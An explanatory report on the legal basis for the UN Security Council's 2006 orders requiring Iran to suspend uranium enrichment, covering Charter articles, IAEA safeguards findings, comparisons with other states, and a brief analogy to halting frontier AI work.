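# Security Council suspension orders based on lost confidence rather than proven weapons intent

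## The Security Council's powers and the dispute over Iran's enrichment

On 31 July 2006 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1696, which obliged Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, including research and development. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have peaceful uses. The United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006) records the Council's stated concern that, after more than three years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, still could not give assurances about undeclared material and activities in Iran. The Council gave Iran one month to comply or face possible sanctions.

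The American representative told the Council that Iran was pursuing a weapon, though no one had proved that it was building one. Iran's representative answered that its programme was peaceful, that treaty law recognised its right to enrich, and that the Council had no legal basis for taking up the matter. The legal scholar Aslı Bâli, writing in 2012 for MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, observed that the order rested on the Council's own authority and not on any finding that Iran had broken the nuclear treaty it had joined. Iran was therefore legally bound, because of doubts about its programme, to stop an activity that can be lawful. A request that the Council halt frontier AI work (training and research aimed at models at or beyond the most capable now existing) would face the same difficulty, since that work also has peaceful uses.

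### What the Charter lets the Council do

The Council's powers come from Chapter V of the UN Charter, which sets up the Council and its voting, and Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace and what the Council may do about them.

Under Article 24, the UN's member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. This authority is limited, at least on paper, because the Council must act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles, and its specific powers are those set out in later chapters of the Charter.

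Article 25 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council's orders binding, because in it members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The IAEA has no comparable power. In *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, a 2006 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Amy Reed conceded that Iran had been legally correct on this point: neither the nuclear treaty nor the agency's statute entitles the IAEA to make a state suspend its fuel-cycle work. The requests to stop enriching that Iran received before July 2006 were therefore not binding. Reed argued that the resolution changed this, and that Iran could no longer rely on its treaty rights, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other international agreement.

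Under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII, the Council "shall determine" whether there is a threat to the peace, whether someone has already broken the peace, or whether a state has committed aggression. It then recommends or decides what to do. Lawyers call the finding of a threat a threat determination. The article does not define a threat. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the UN's guide to Council practice, describes the determination as a precondition for enforcement measures. It also notes that the threat need not be a particular war. The Council has also identified generic threats, such as terrorist acts and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1696 contains no explicit threat determination, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences.

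Article 40 covers the period before the Council settles on a response. To keep a situation from getting worse, the Council may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures that it considers "necessary or desirable". These measures do not prejudice the parties' rights, claims or position, so a state that stops an activity under Article 40 does not concede that it had no right to continue. If the state refuses to stop, the Council "shall duly take account" of the refusal. The United Nations guide lists troop withdrawals, ceasefires and access for humanitarian aid as typical provisional measures. Halting an industrial programme in a country at peace is unlike these examples.

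Article 41 allows the Security Council to impose binding measures short of armed force. These "may include" breaks in economic relations, in rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic and radio links, and in diplomatic relations. The list is not exhaustive, and the Council has gone well beyond it. Today the Council usually imposes sanctions such as arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions, but it also used Article 41 to create the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

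Article 42 lets the Council authorise military action by air, sea or land if it considers that Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" mean that it need not try sanctions first. States never concluded the agreements that would have given the UN its own army, so in practice the Council authorises others to fight. In dealing with Iran in 2006, the Council used Article 40 in July and Article 41 in December, but did not authorise force.

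The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. On anything other than procedure, Article 27 requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member that does not support a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution passes if it still gets nine votes, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on the reference site The Procedure of the UN Security Council, recounts an early example from 1 August 1947, when the British representative announced an abstention and asked the Council not to treat it as a veto. The Syrian president of the Council replied that deliberate abstention did not count as one, and no member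 objected.

Any seven members of the Council, permanent or not, can defeat a resolution by not voting for it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52, paragraph 3. This requirement does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a binding measure aimed at itself. Iran had no seat on the Council and no veto in 2006.

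### Why enrichment serves both purposes

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Uranium-235, which can, makes up 0.72 per cent, according to the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023), and most reactors need a higher concentration. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment separates them by their slight difference in mass. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. The gain from each centrifuge is very small, so a plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them in a chain.

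The same kind of machine enriches uranium for reactors and for weapons. Most commercial reactors run on uranium with less than about 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want more than 90 per cent, with 93 often cited as the ideal. The IAEA counts uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched and the rest as highly enriched.

The gap between 5 and 90 looks wide, and in terms of effort it isn't. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, works through the arithmetic. The uranium a plant must feed in for each kilogram of product follows from conserving the two isotopes:

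F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

Here F is the mass of feed and P the mass of product, while xp, xf and xt are the uranium-235 fractions in the product, the feed and the waste. A plant that enriches 5 per cent reactor fuel to 93 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in its waste needs (0.93 − 0.003) / (0.05 − 0.003), or about 19.7 kilograms of fuel, per kilogram of weapons material.

Physicists measure the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units. Each kilogram of 5 per cent fuel takes 7.29 units to make from natural uranium, so those 19.7 kilograms take about 143.6 units. Enriching them to 93 per cent takes another 58. A plant that has made ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done 71 per cent of the total work of 201.6 units. The share is this high because most of the work is removing uranium-238, which falls from roughly 142 atoms for every atom of uranium-235 in natural uranium to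 19 at 5 per cent.

The size of an enrichment plant doesn't show its purpose either. By Holdren's figures, about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can fuel one large power reactor, and the same machines could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year, depending on the design. Before the military strikes of June 2025, Iran's total capacity was too small to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr, which Russia already supplies with fuel. In theory, that capacity could still have produced enough enriched uranium for about six simple bombs a year. Holdren thought Iran most likely had a mixture of motives: a weapons option, insurance against Russia cutting off fuel supplies, and a start on fuelling future reactors.

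Iran was far from that capacity when the Council first acted. In INSS's *Security Council Resolution 1737*, a January 2007 Israeli commentary that was severely critical of Iran, Ephraim Asculai put the country's output at very small amounts of uranium enriched to below 5 per cent.

### The treaty bargain and what inspectors can see

The relevant law starts with the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which divides its parties into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties, including Iran, are non-nuclear-weapon states and take on the heavier duties.

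In Article II, those states promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. In Article III, they agree to let the IAEA verify that promise through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to keep nuclear material from being diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. In return, Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, along with a share in the exchange of equipment and know-how.

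Article IV does not mention enrichment. It requires parties to exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which cover the transfer and acquisition of weapons, but not with Article III, which covers safeguards. This wording leaves room to argue over whether a state keeps its full right if it has hidden work from inspectors but has not been shown to seek a bomb.

Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) covers all source and special fissionable material (mainly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all peaceful nuclear activities on Iran's territory or under its control. Iran keeps the accounts, and the agency checks them with its own measurements, backed by containment and surveillance. Under Article 28, the aim is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities to weapons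 "or for purposes unknown". The technical result is a statement, for each accounting area, of how much material is unaccounted for and the margin of error.

Article 19 of the agreement is more relevant to the events of 2006. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors may report Iran to the Security Council if it concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that none of the nuclear material under safeguards has been diverted to weapons. The Board does not have to find that diversion took place. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to provide further assurance.

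On paper, a comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all nuclear material in the country. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explained to the US Congress in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that, in practice, inspectors can visit and monitor only what the government has declared. Iraq is a well-known example of this weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors there uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that the IAEA's annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed.

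The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. This includes research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain enrichment and reactor components, and general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may request access to undeclared locations on 24 hours' notice and, for some inspections, to declared facilities on as little as two hours' notice. They may also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for traces of unreported material. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page, these measures let the agency give "much greater assurance" that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

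The protocol is voluntary, and Iran never ratified it. Iran did cooperate with its requirements for a time before February 2006, and again from January 2016 until February 2021, when, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its parliament directed it to stop. Where no protocol applies, the IAEA ordinarily cannot rule out hidden work, whether or not there is any. In Iran's case, the agency had a further reason for doubt, because it had already found things that Iran should have declared.

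### From the 2002 disclosures to the 2026 report

- **August 2002.** News emerged of a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran formally declared both to the IAEA in February 2003, according to Christopher Ford (2012), in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*.
- **November 2003.** During talks with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, Iran undertook to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily. Reed records that it broke the terms intermittently until a more specific agreement in November 2004.
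- **10 August 2005.** Iran removed the IAEA's seals from its conversion plant at Esfahan and prepared to make the gas that centrifuges need.
- **February 2006.** The IAEA Board asked its director general to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran stopped cooperating with the Additional Protocol.
- **31 July 2006.** The Council adopted resolution 1696 by fourteen votes to one. Qatar voted against, objecting to the timing.
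- **23 December 2006.** After Iran let the deadline pass, the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions in resolution 1737. Bâli counts five further resolutions up to June 2011.
- **2015.** Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear deal, under which the Council's earlier resolutions ceased to apply.
- **12 June 2025.** The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, a date given in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes. The United States also struck nuclear sites that month.
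- **Later in 2025.** The old resolutions came back into force through snapback, a procedure for restoring them without a new vote in their favour.
- **9 September 2026.** The Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council again. It was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), which carried the Associated Press story. The AP traces the move to the June 2025 finding and to uranium traces at undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead cites a non-compliance finding of June 2026, over Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed facilities. China and Russia voted against the report, and both can veto whatever the Council might do with it.

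## How unresolved inspection questions became a referral

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, gives the agency's Board of Governors two ways to bring a state's nuclear programme before the Security Council, and the Board used both in Iran's case. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance with a safeguards agreement to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and "shall report" the case to the Council and the General Assembly. Article III.B.4 is broader and does not mention a breach. It requires the agency to notify the Council whenever the agency's work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council".

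The Board can do little on its own. If a state fails to correct its non-compliance, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, where all member states sit, can also suspend the state's membership privileges, but none of these measures stops a plant that the state built itself.

### What Iran had hidden

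The evidence for both of the Board's findings came largely from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), or GOV/2003/75, which Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, sent to the Board on 10 November 2003. Three weeks earlier Iran had written to him promising full transparency and admitting much that it had previously denied. Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had made small amounts of enriched uranium by both methods and had separated a little plutonium, without reporting either to the agency as its safeguards agreement required.

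Iran admitted several activities only after inspectors had found evidence of them. It imported uranium hexafluoride gas in 1991, and inspectors later noticed that 1.9 kilograms were missing from the cylinders. Iranian officials first blamed evaporation through leaking valves. In October 2003 they conceded that they had used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. They had also denied making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step towards that gas, until the agency detected it in waste in July 2003.

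ElBaradei reported that most of the breaches involved limited quantities of material, which would have needed further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. But the breaches concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. He had "no evidence" so far that the hidden work was related to a weapons programme, but given Iran's past pattern of concealment, he expected the agency to need some time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

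### The finding of non-compliance

On 24 September 2005 the IAEA Board adopted the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2005/77). In paragraph 1, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", which ElBaradei had set out in 2003, amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C.

A finding of non-compliance required proof that Iran had failed to report things it had to report, and Iran had largely supplied that proof itself. The Board also had to judge the failures serious, because it does not treat every bookkeeping lapse as non-compliance. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, interpreted the Statute as reserving the term for breaches of "actual or potential proliferation significance". He proposed asking whether the hidden work involved enrichment or reprocessing,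 whether the breaches formed a pattern, and whether the state had obstructed inspectors. Iran did badly on all three questions, and the Board could answer them without knowing what Iran wanted the material for.

The Board could also have used Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets it report a state without finding diversion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains from the negotiating history that the drafters of the standard agreement included this provision because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. They also covered diversion to "purposes unknown", so that inspectors would not have to find a weapon. Carlson nevertheless thinks that the Board cannot simply equate an unknown purpose with diversion, and needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not. The Board did not cite Article 19 in GOV/2005/77. By relying on the reporting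 failures, it avoided having to decide whether Iran had probably diverted anything.

Lawyers disagree about what the finding means for the nuclear treaty. Carlson argues that non-compliance with a safeguards agreement violates Article III of the treaty, under which states accept safeguards, and may in some circumstances violate the ban on acquiring weapons in Article II. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the treaty only obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement, and that compliance with the agreement is a separate matter between the state and the agency. On either view, the Board had not found that Iran was seeking a bomb.

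The timing is awkward for the Board because it had known the facts behind paragraph 1 since November 2003, and the IAEA's director general reported to it in September 2005 that inspectors had identified no additional failures. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, explains the delay in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. Nearly all Board members were content to hold back in 2003 because France, Germany and the United Kingdom had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. That reason no longer applied once Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005.

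Iran's representative, Javad Zarif, later complained to the Security Council that Iran's refusal to give up fuel-cycle work was the "sole reason" for the resolutions against it (UN Security Council, *5500th meeting*, 2006). His account of what prompted the vote is close to the truth, but the breaches were real, and the Board could have acted on them two years earlier.

Governments, rather than inspectors, also chose the word "non-compliance". *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the United States pressed ElBaradei to use it in 2003, hoping to trigger a report to the Council, while the three European governments wanted him to avoid it. His legal office advised that he had discretion, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. He wrote "breaches", and the agency's staff never applied "non-compliance" to Iran. Jenkins thinks that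 ElBaradei would most probably not have found Iran non-compliant in 2005 either, had the decision been his alone.

### The absence of confidence

In paragraph 2 the Board made a different kind of finding. It cited Iran's history of concealment, the nature of the hidden activities, and issues that emerged as inspectors verified the declarations Iran had made since September 2002. It said these had resulted in an "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful, and that all of this together had raised questions within the Council's competence. The wording about the Council's competence comes from Article III.B.4.

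In preamble (h), the Board said it was "Uncertain of Iran's motives" in failing to make important declarations for so long and in pursuing a policy of concealment up to October 2003. It treated this uncertainty as grounds for concern. A government might hide enrichment because it wants a bomb, or because it expects other governments to block the work if they learn of it. The second explanation was plausible because, as Zarif reminded the Council, the United States was still urging Russia as late as January 2003 to stop helping with the power reactor at Bushehr.

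Paragraph 2 therefore needed evidence of concealment, sensitive work and open questions, but no proof of purpose. This matched earlier practice. Jenkins compared the five cases in which the Board had by then found and reported non-compliance, and concluded that members had been content with evidence, "or even just grounds for suspicion", that a state wanted the capacity to produce nuclear weapons, which falls well short of a decision to make them. That standard is easily met for enrichment, since any state that masters it gains much of that capacity whatever its plans, so the judgment then depends mostly on the concealment.

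The second finding added a reason to keep the case open. Iran could correct the breaches in paragraph 1 by filing the missing reports, handing over design information and showing inspectors the material, and the Board noted that ElBaradei had reported good progress on this. If the Board had found only these breaches, Iran could have argued that the matter was nearly closed. Carlson explains that correcting known violations may not be enough, because the discovery of one hidden activity raises the possibility of others. The second finding also tied the case to international peace and security, though the Board did not call Iran's programme a threat, which is for the Council to decide.

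Confidence is hard to measure, so a state cannot know in advance how much disclosure will restore it. To help resolve its doubts, the Board gave Iran a list of steps, some of which went beyond Iran's legal obligations. These included letting inspectors interview individuals, read procurement papers, examine dual-use equipment and visit certain military-owned workshops. The Board wanted them because, as ElBaradei had told it, the agency's legal authority to look into possible weapons work "is limited". Safeguards apply to nuclear material, and an office that designs warheads without handling any is largely outside their scope.

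### From the finding to the report

The Board adopted GOV/2005/77 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa among the states that abstained. According to Anna Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Board members almost always act by consensus and had voted only twice in two decades. She also records that the first draft would have sent Iran straight to the Council, and that its sponsors removed this for members who wanted more time for diplomacy. Under the final text, the Board would decide later on the timing and content of both the report under Article XII.C and the notification under Article III.B.4. The Statute sets no deadline, so the Board could wait, but according to Jenkins it had reported every other case within days.

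In January 2006 Iran broke the seals at its centrifuge sites and announced that it was resuming research. On 31 January Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of safeguards, briefed the Board on what remained unexplained, giving facts without assessing what they meant. *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) forwarded his brief to the Council. Inspectors still did not know the source of all the enriched uranium particles they had found on Iranian equipment. Iran had obtained drawings of the P-2 centrifuge in the mid-1990s, and inspectors doubted its statement that it had done no work on the design between 1995 and 2002. They had also seen a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making weapon components. Iran said its foreign suppliers had provided the document without being asked. Heinonen also raised allegations of work on explosives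 and a missile re-entry vehicle.

On 4 February the 35-member Board adopted resolution GOV/2006/14, which asked ElBaradei to report Iran to the Council. The Arms Control Association reported a vote of 27 to 3, with five abstentions. Cuba and Syria, which had not been on the Board in September, joined Venezuela in voting against. Russia and China now voted in favour. They had agreed with the Western governments on 30 January that the Council would take no action until after the Board's March meeting.

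The Board's language about Iran had also changed. In September it had lacked confidence that the programme was exclusively peaceful. In February it called on Iran to understand that there was a "lack of confidence in Iran's intentions" in seeking to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb. In a draft that RFE/RL published, "the Board" lacked confidence, but the adopted wording does not specify who did. Doubting Iran's intentions is closer to an accusation than doubting its programme, but the February wording still describes only what outsiders believed, not what Iran had decided.

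Iran responded to the referral within two days by ending its cooperation under the Additional Protocol. Only the week before, Heinonen had told the Board that Iran was acting as if the protocol were in force and was giving access on time. Iran had been referred partly because inspectors could not rule out hidden work, and its response took away much of the access they needed to do so.

### What inspectors had and had not concluded

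Both sides quoted the agency's reports in their own favour. This was easy because the reports contain several kinds of result, and a state can have more than one at once.

| Inspection result | What the agency has established | Iran in early 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion found | Nuclear material has gone to weapons or to purposes unknown | No. The agency had seen no diversion to weapons |
| Undeclared activity found | The state hid material, plants or processing that it should have reported | Yes, for the period up to October 2003 |
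| Declared material accounted for | The material on the state's books is where it should be | Yes |
| No conclusion yet on undeclared activity | The agency has not finished checking whether anything is still hidden | Yes |

Zarif quoted ElBaradei's February 2006 report that the agency had accounted for all declared nuclear material in Iran and had not seen any diversion to weapons. The resolution's sponsors relied on the fact that the agency had not reached a conclusion about undeclared activity. These positions are compatible, because an audit of declared material cannot establish whether a state has more that it never declared.

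Carlson would not clear Iran of diversion so readily. He thinks the term also covers undeclared material, and that the discovery of a secret enrichment plant is enough to presume diversion until the state shows otherwise. Yet when he compared the Board's cases in 2009, he still listed diversion in Iran as "under investigation".

Zarif's best argument was about equal treatment. He told the Council that, by the agency's count, 45 other countries were in the same category as Iran, including 14 in Europe, several Council members and one of the resolution's three sponsors. He meant Germany, since the other two sponsors, France and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons.

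His figure was correct. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2005 listed 46 states, including Iran, for which it had accounted for declared material but was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. If anything, he understated the point, because the statement for 2004 covers another 82 states that were not applying an Additional Protocol and so were even further from a clean result. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists 61 states in the same category as the 46, out of 137 with a protocol in force. If the lack of a conclusion about undeclared material were enough for a referral, the Board would have to refer a large part of the IAEA's member states.

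Iran's record, however, was different. In the same statement for 2005, the agency singled out Iran among the 46 as having previously engaged in undeclared nuclear activities and having been found in non-compliance by the Board. Emyr Jones Parry, the British representative, cited the missing conclusion together with Iran's "history of concealment" when he spoke to the Council. The distinction is fair, because Germany was only waiting for a long audit to finish, while Iranian officials had given inspectors false accounts of where their uranium had gone, which made a second hidden plant a serious possibility.

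But the reply works only if the case rests on concealment, and the Board itself described Iran's policy of concealment as having ended in October 2003. Iran had also not always been the only state with unreported activities. In its statement for 2004, the agency counted three states that had failed to report nuclear activities "of varying significance". Whether Iran was treated equally therefore depends on how the Board treated other states that had hidden something.

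### How the Board treated other states

Carlson's 2009 comparison includes Iran and the three states most useful to compare with it. The table adds what the Board did about each.

| State | Diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose | Undeclared production of fissile material | Intention to scale up | Obstruction of inspectors | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (2004) | No | Yes | No | No | Concern, but no finding of non-compliance |
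| Egypt (2005) | No | Very small experiments, with no plutonium separated | No | No | Concern, but no finding of non-compliance |
| Libya (2004) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Non-compliance, reported for information only |
| Iran (2005–06) | Under investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Non-compliance, reported with a list of steps for Iran to take |

South Korea is the hardest case for the Board to defend. Scientists there had made small quantities of fissile material from undeclared nuclear material over an extended period, and inspectors reported that some of the country's authorities had at first acted in ways that looked like concealment. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known. It also gave weight to the end of the work and the lack of evidence of a government plan to gain a weapons capacity. Jenkins defends the outcome because later events supported it, but he concedes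 that a formal finding and a report to the Council would have been better for the system. The following year, South Korea was one of the 22 states that voted to find Iran non-compliant.

Egypt's experiments were even smaller, and Carlson attributes both countries' failures partly to poor training and weak domestic regulators. He saw no intention to scale up in either country. But Iran was building a commercial-scale enrichment plant at Natanz, so the Board had a non-political reason to treat it differently.

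Libya's case shows that the gravity of the breach did not decide what happened next. Libya had admitted to seeking nuclear weapons, which Iran never did, and had done worse than anyone had proved against Iran. But it had agreed in December 2003 to give up the programme, and by 2004 other governments believed they knew what it had been doing and that it was stopping. The Board found Libya non-compliant but reported the case to the Council "for information purposes only", and Findlay records that the Council took this as a hint not to act and did nothing. Iran's case went to the Council with demands attached because of doubt about what Iran would do next, which the Board had expressed in paragraph 2.

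Of the five states Carlson lists as non-compliant, he records diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose for Iraq, Romania, North Korea and Libya, but not for Iran. The Board had thus acted on greater uncertainty about Iran than in any earlier case.

The Board found Syria non-compliant in 2011 over an undeclared reactor. Carlson had noted in 2009 that Syria was refusing to let inspectors into a number of suspect locations. Such refusals make a finding easier to justify, because the state itself is preventing the agency from reaching a conclusion. Even so, Findlay found that support on the Board had declined steadily from one non-compliance case to the next, with more members abstaining. He attributes this partly to political divisions and partly to evidence that had become more technical and ambiguous.

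The Board returned to the two-part form in June 2025. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), it found Iran non-compliant, identified questions for the Council under Article III.B.4, and again put off the report. It did not request the report until September 2026.

### Whether the Board could require a voluntary suspension

The Board had always described the suspension of enrichment as Iran's own choice. In GOV/2005/77 it called this a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure" and only urged Iran to resume the suspension. GOV/2006/14 went further, stating that the Board "deems it necessary" for Iran to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including research and development. It asked ElBaradei to tell the Council that "these steps are required" of Iran. Yet the same resolution described confidence-building measures as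 "voluntary, and non legally binding". Those words are not in the draft that RFE/RL published, so somebody added them during the negotiations, presumably to reassure governments that wanted to protect their own right to enrich.

ElBaradei's covering letter to the Council mentions the steps "required of" Iran but leaves out the qualification. A Council member who read only the letter could have thought Iran was already breaking an obligation.

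The Board had no obvious power to make the suspension obligatory. Article XII.C lets it call on a state to remedy its non-compliance, but Iran's non-compliance was a failure to report, and enriching uranium at a declared plant under inspection does not repeat that failure. Article 18 of the safeguards agreement is a better candidate, because it allows the Board to demand, without delay, any action that is "essential and urgent" for verifying that a state has not diverted nuclear material. One could argue that inspectors can reconstruct the programme's past more easily while it is suspended.

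The Board had used this power for other things. In September 2003 it decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy its failures and cooperate fully by the end of October, but it called on Iran to suspend enrichment in a separate paragraph, without those words. Inspectors also verify working enrichment plants in other countries, so it is difficult to argue that they could do so in Iran only if enrichment stopped.

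The two statements in GOV/2006/14 can be reconciled if "required" means required for confidence. Iran could legally continue enriching, and the Board could remain unconvinced and tell the Council so. Governments on the Council seem to have understood it this way. In July 2006 Jones Parry said the new resolution "makes the IAEA-required suspension mandatory", and his Russian colleague, Vitaly Churkin, said much the same. They would not have needed to say this if the Board had already bound Iran.

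Zarif concluded instead that the Council was violating the Board's own resolutions by turning a voluntary measure into a duty. This is the weaker part of his case, because the Board was describing what Iran owed the IAEA when it called the suspension voluntary. The Board could not limit what the Council might order under the Charter.

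## Whether the Council found a threat to the peace

The Charter, unlike the IAEA Board, could limit what the Council ordered. Article 39 requires the Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists before it imposes enforcement measures. The Council acted under Chapter VII when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and when it imposed sanctions that December, but it did not state either time that it had found a threat. If it made the finding tacitly, it treated lost confidence as enough to establish a threat. If it made no finding, either the orders did not need one or they were unlawful.

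### What the preambles contain

A resolution opens with a preamble giving the Council's reasons, followed by its orders in numbered paragraphs. If the Council has found a threat to the peace, it normally says so near the end of the preamble, just before the clause that names the Charter power it is using. When the Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, for example, it first determined that the situation there continued to be a threat to international peace and security.

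In the preamble of resolution 1696, the Council recalled its statement of March 2006 and the right of the nuclear treaty's parties to peaceful nuclear energy. It then expressed "serious concern" in four clauses. The first is about the IAEA's many reports and resolutions on Iran. The second is about the issues still open in February 2006, including topics that "could have a military nuclear dimension", and the agency's inability to conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. The third is about the "gaps in knowledge" that remained after more than three years of inspection. In the fourth, the Council objected that Iran had not taken the steps "essential to build confidence", had resumed enrichment work and had stopped cooperating under the Additional Protocol. All four clauses describe what inspectors did not know or what Iran had not done to reassure them. The closest they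 come to accusing Iran of seeking weapons is the statement that some topics "could have" a military dimension.

A threat determination would normally appear after the resolution's two clauses on diplomacy. At that point, the UN Security Council instead expressed concern about the "proliferation risks" of Iran's programme, called itself mindful of its primary responsibility for peace and security, and said it was "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation". "Primary responsibility" comes from Article 24 of the UN Charter and "aggravation of the situation" from Article 40, but none of the wording comes from Article 39, and "determined" here means only "resolved". The final clause invokes Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". The word "threat" does not appear anywhere in the resolution.

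The preamble of resolution 1737 repeats most of this, but the Council also deplored Iran's refusal to take the required steps and extended the clause on proliferation risks to cover Iran's continuing failure to comply with resolution 1696. It said it was determined to give effect to its decisions, a phrase from Article 41, under which it then acted. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) likewise presents the sanctions as a way to enforce the unmet July demand. Iran's disobedience had given the Council a further ground for acting by December, but the Council did not call that disobedience a threat to the peace either.

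### How the threat wording came out

Council members had argued over the word "threat" since negotiating the presidential statement of 29 March, a non-binding text that needed every member's agreement. According to the *May 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the negotiators disagreed over whether to determine that Iran's programme was a threat and settled on "words containing an inference in that regard". France, the United Kingdom and the United States then sought an explicit finding in a resolution that would also make the request to suspend enrichment legally binding.

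On 3 May France and the United Kingdom introduced a draft under Chapter VII. In *Remarks by U.S. Permanent Representative to the United Nations John R. Bolton* (2006), the American ambassador told reporters that the fundamental question was whether Russia and China would accept a Chapter VII resolution because of the threat from Iran. If they did, he was willing to see "what else is possible". He also pointed out that the text did not need their support, since they would acquiesce in its terms by abstaining.

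Security Council Report's *June 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006) describes three objections from Russia and China. They argued that all Council resolutions are binding, so the Council did not need Chapter VII to bind Iran. They also said that Chapter VII was for concrete measures to restore peace, and that the draft resolution could prepare the way for military intervention, which they opposed unless someone proved that Iran was acquiring nuclear weapons. The Western governments replied that enrichment was a proliferation risk, that Iran had not been open about it, and that the Council therefore had to act preventively.

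A threat finding does not authorise an attack, and Taipei Times' *`Tough' Iran resolution proposed at UN* (2006) explained that the Council would need a separate resolution to authorise sanctions or war. But the United States and the United Kingdom had cited old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003, so Russia had reason to fear that this requirement would not prevent an attack.

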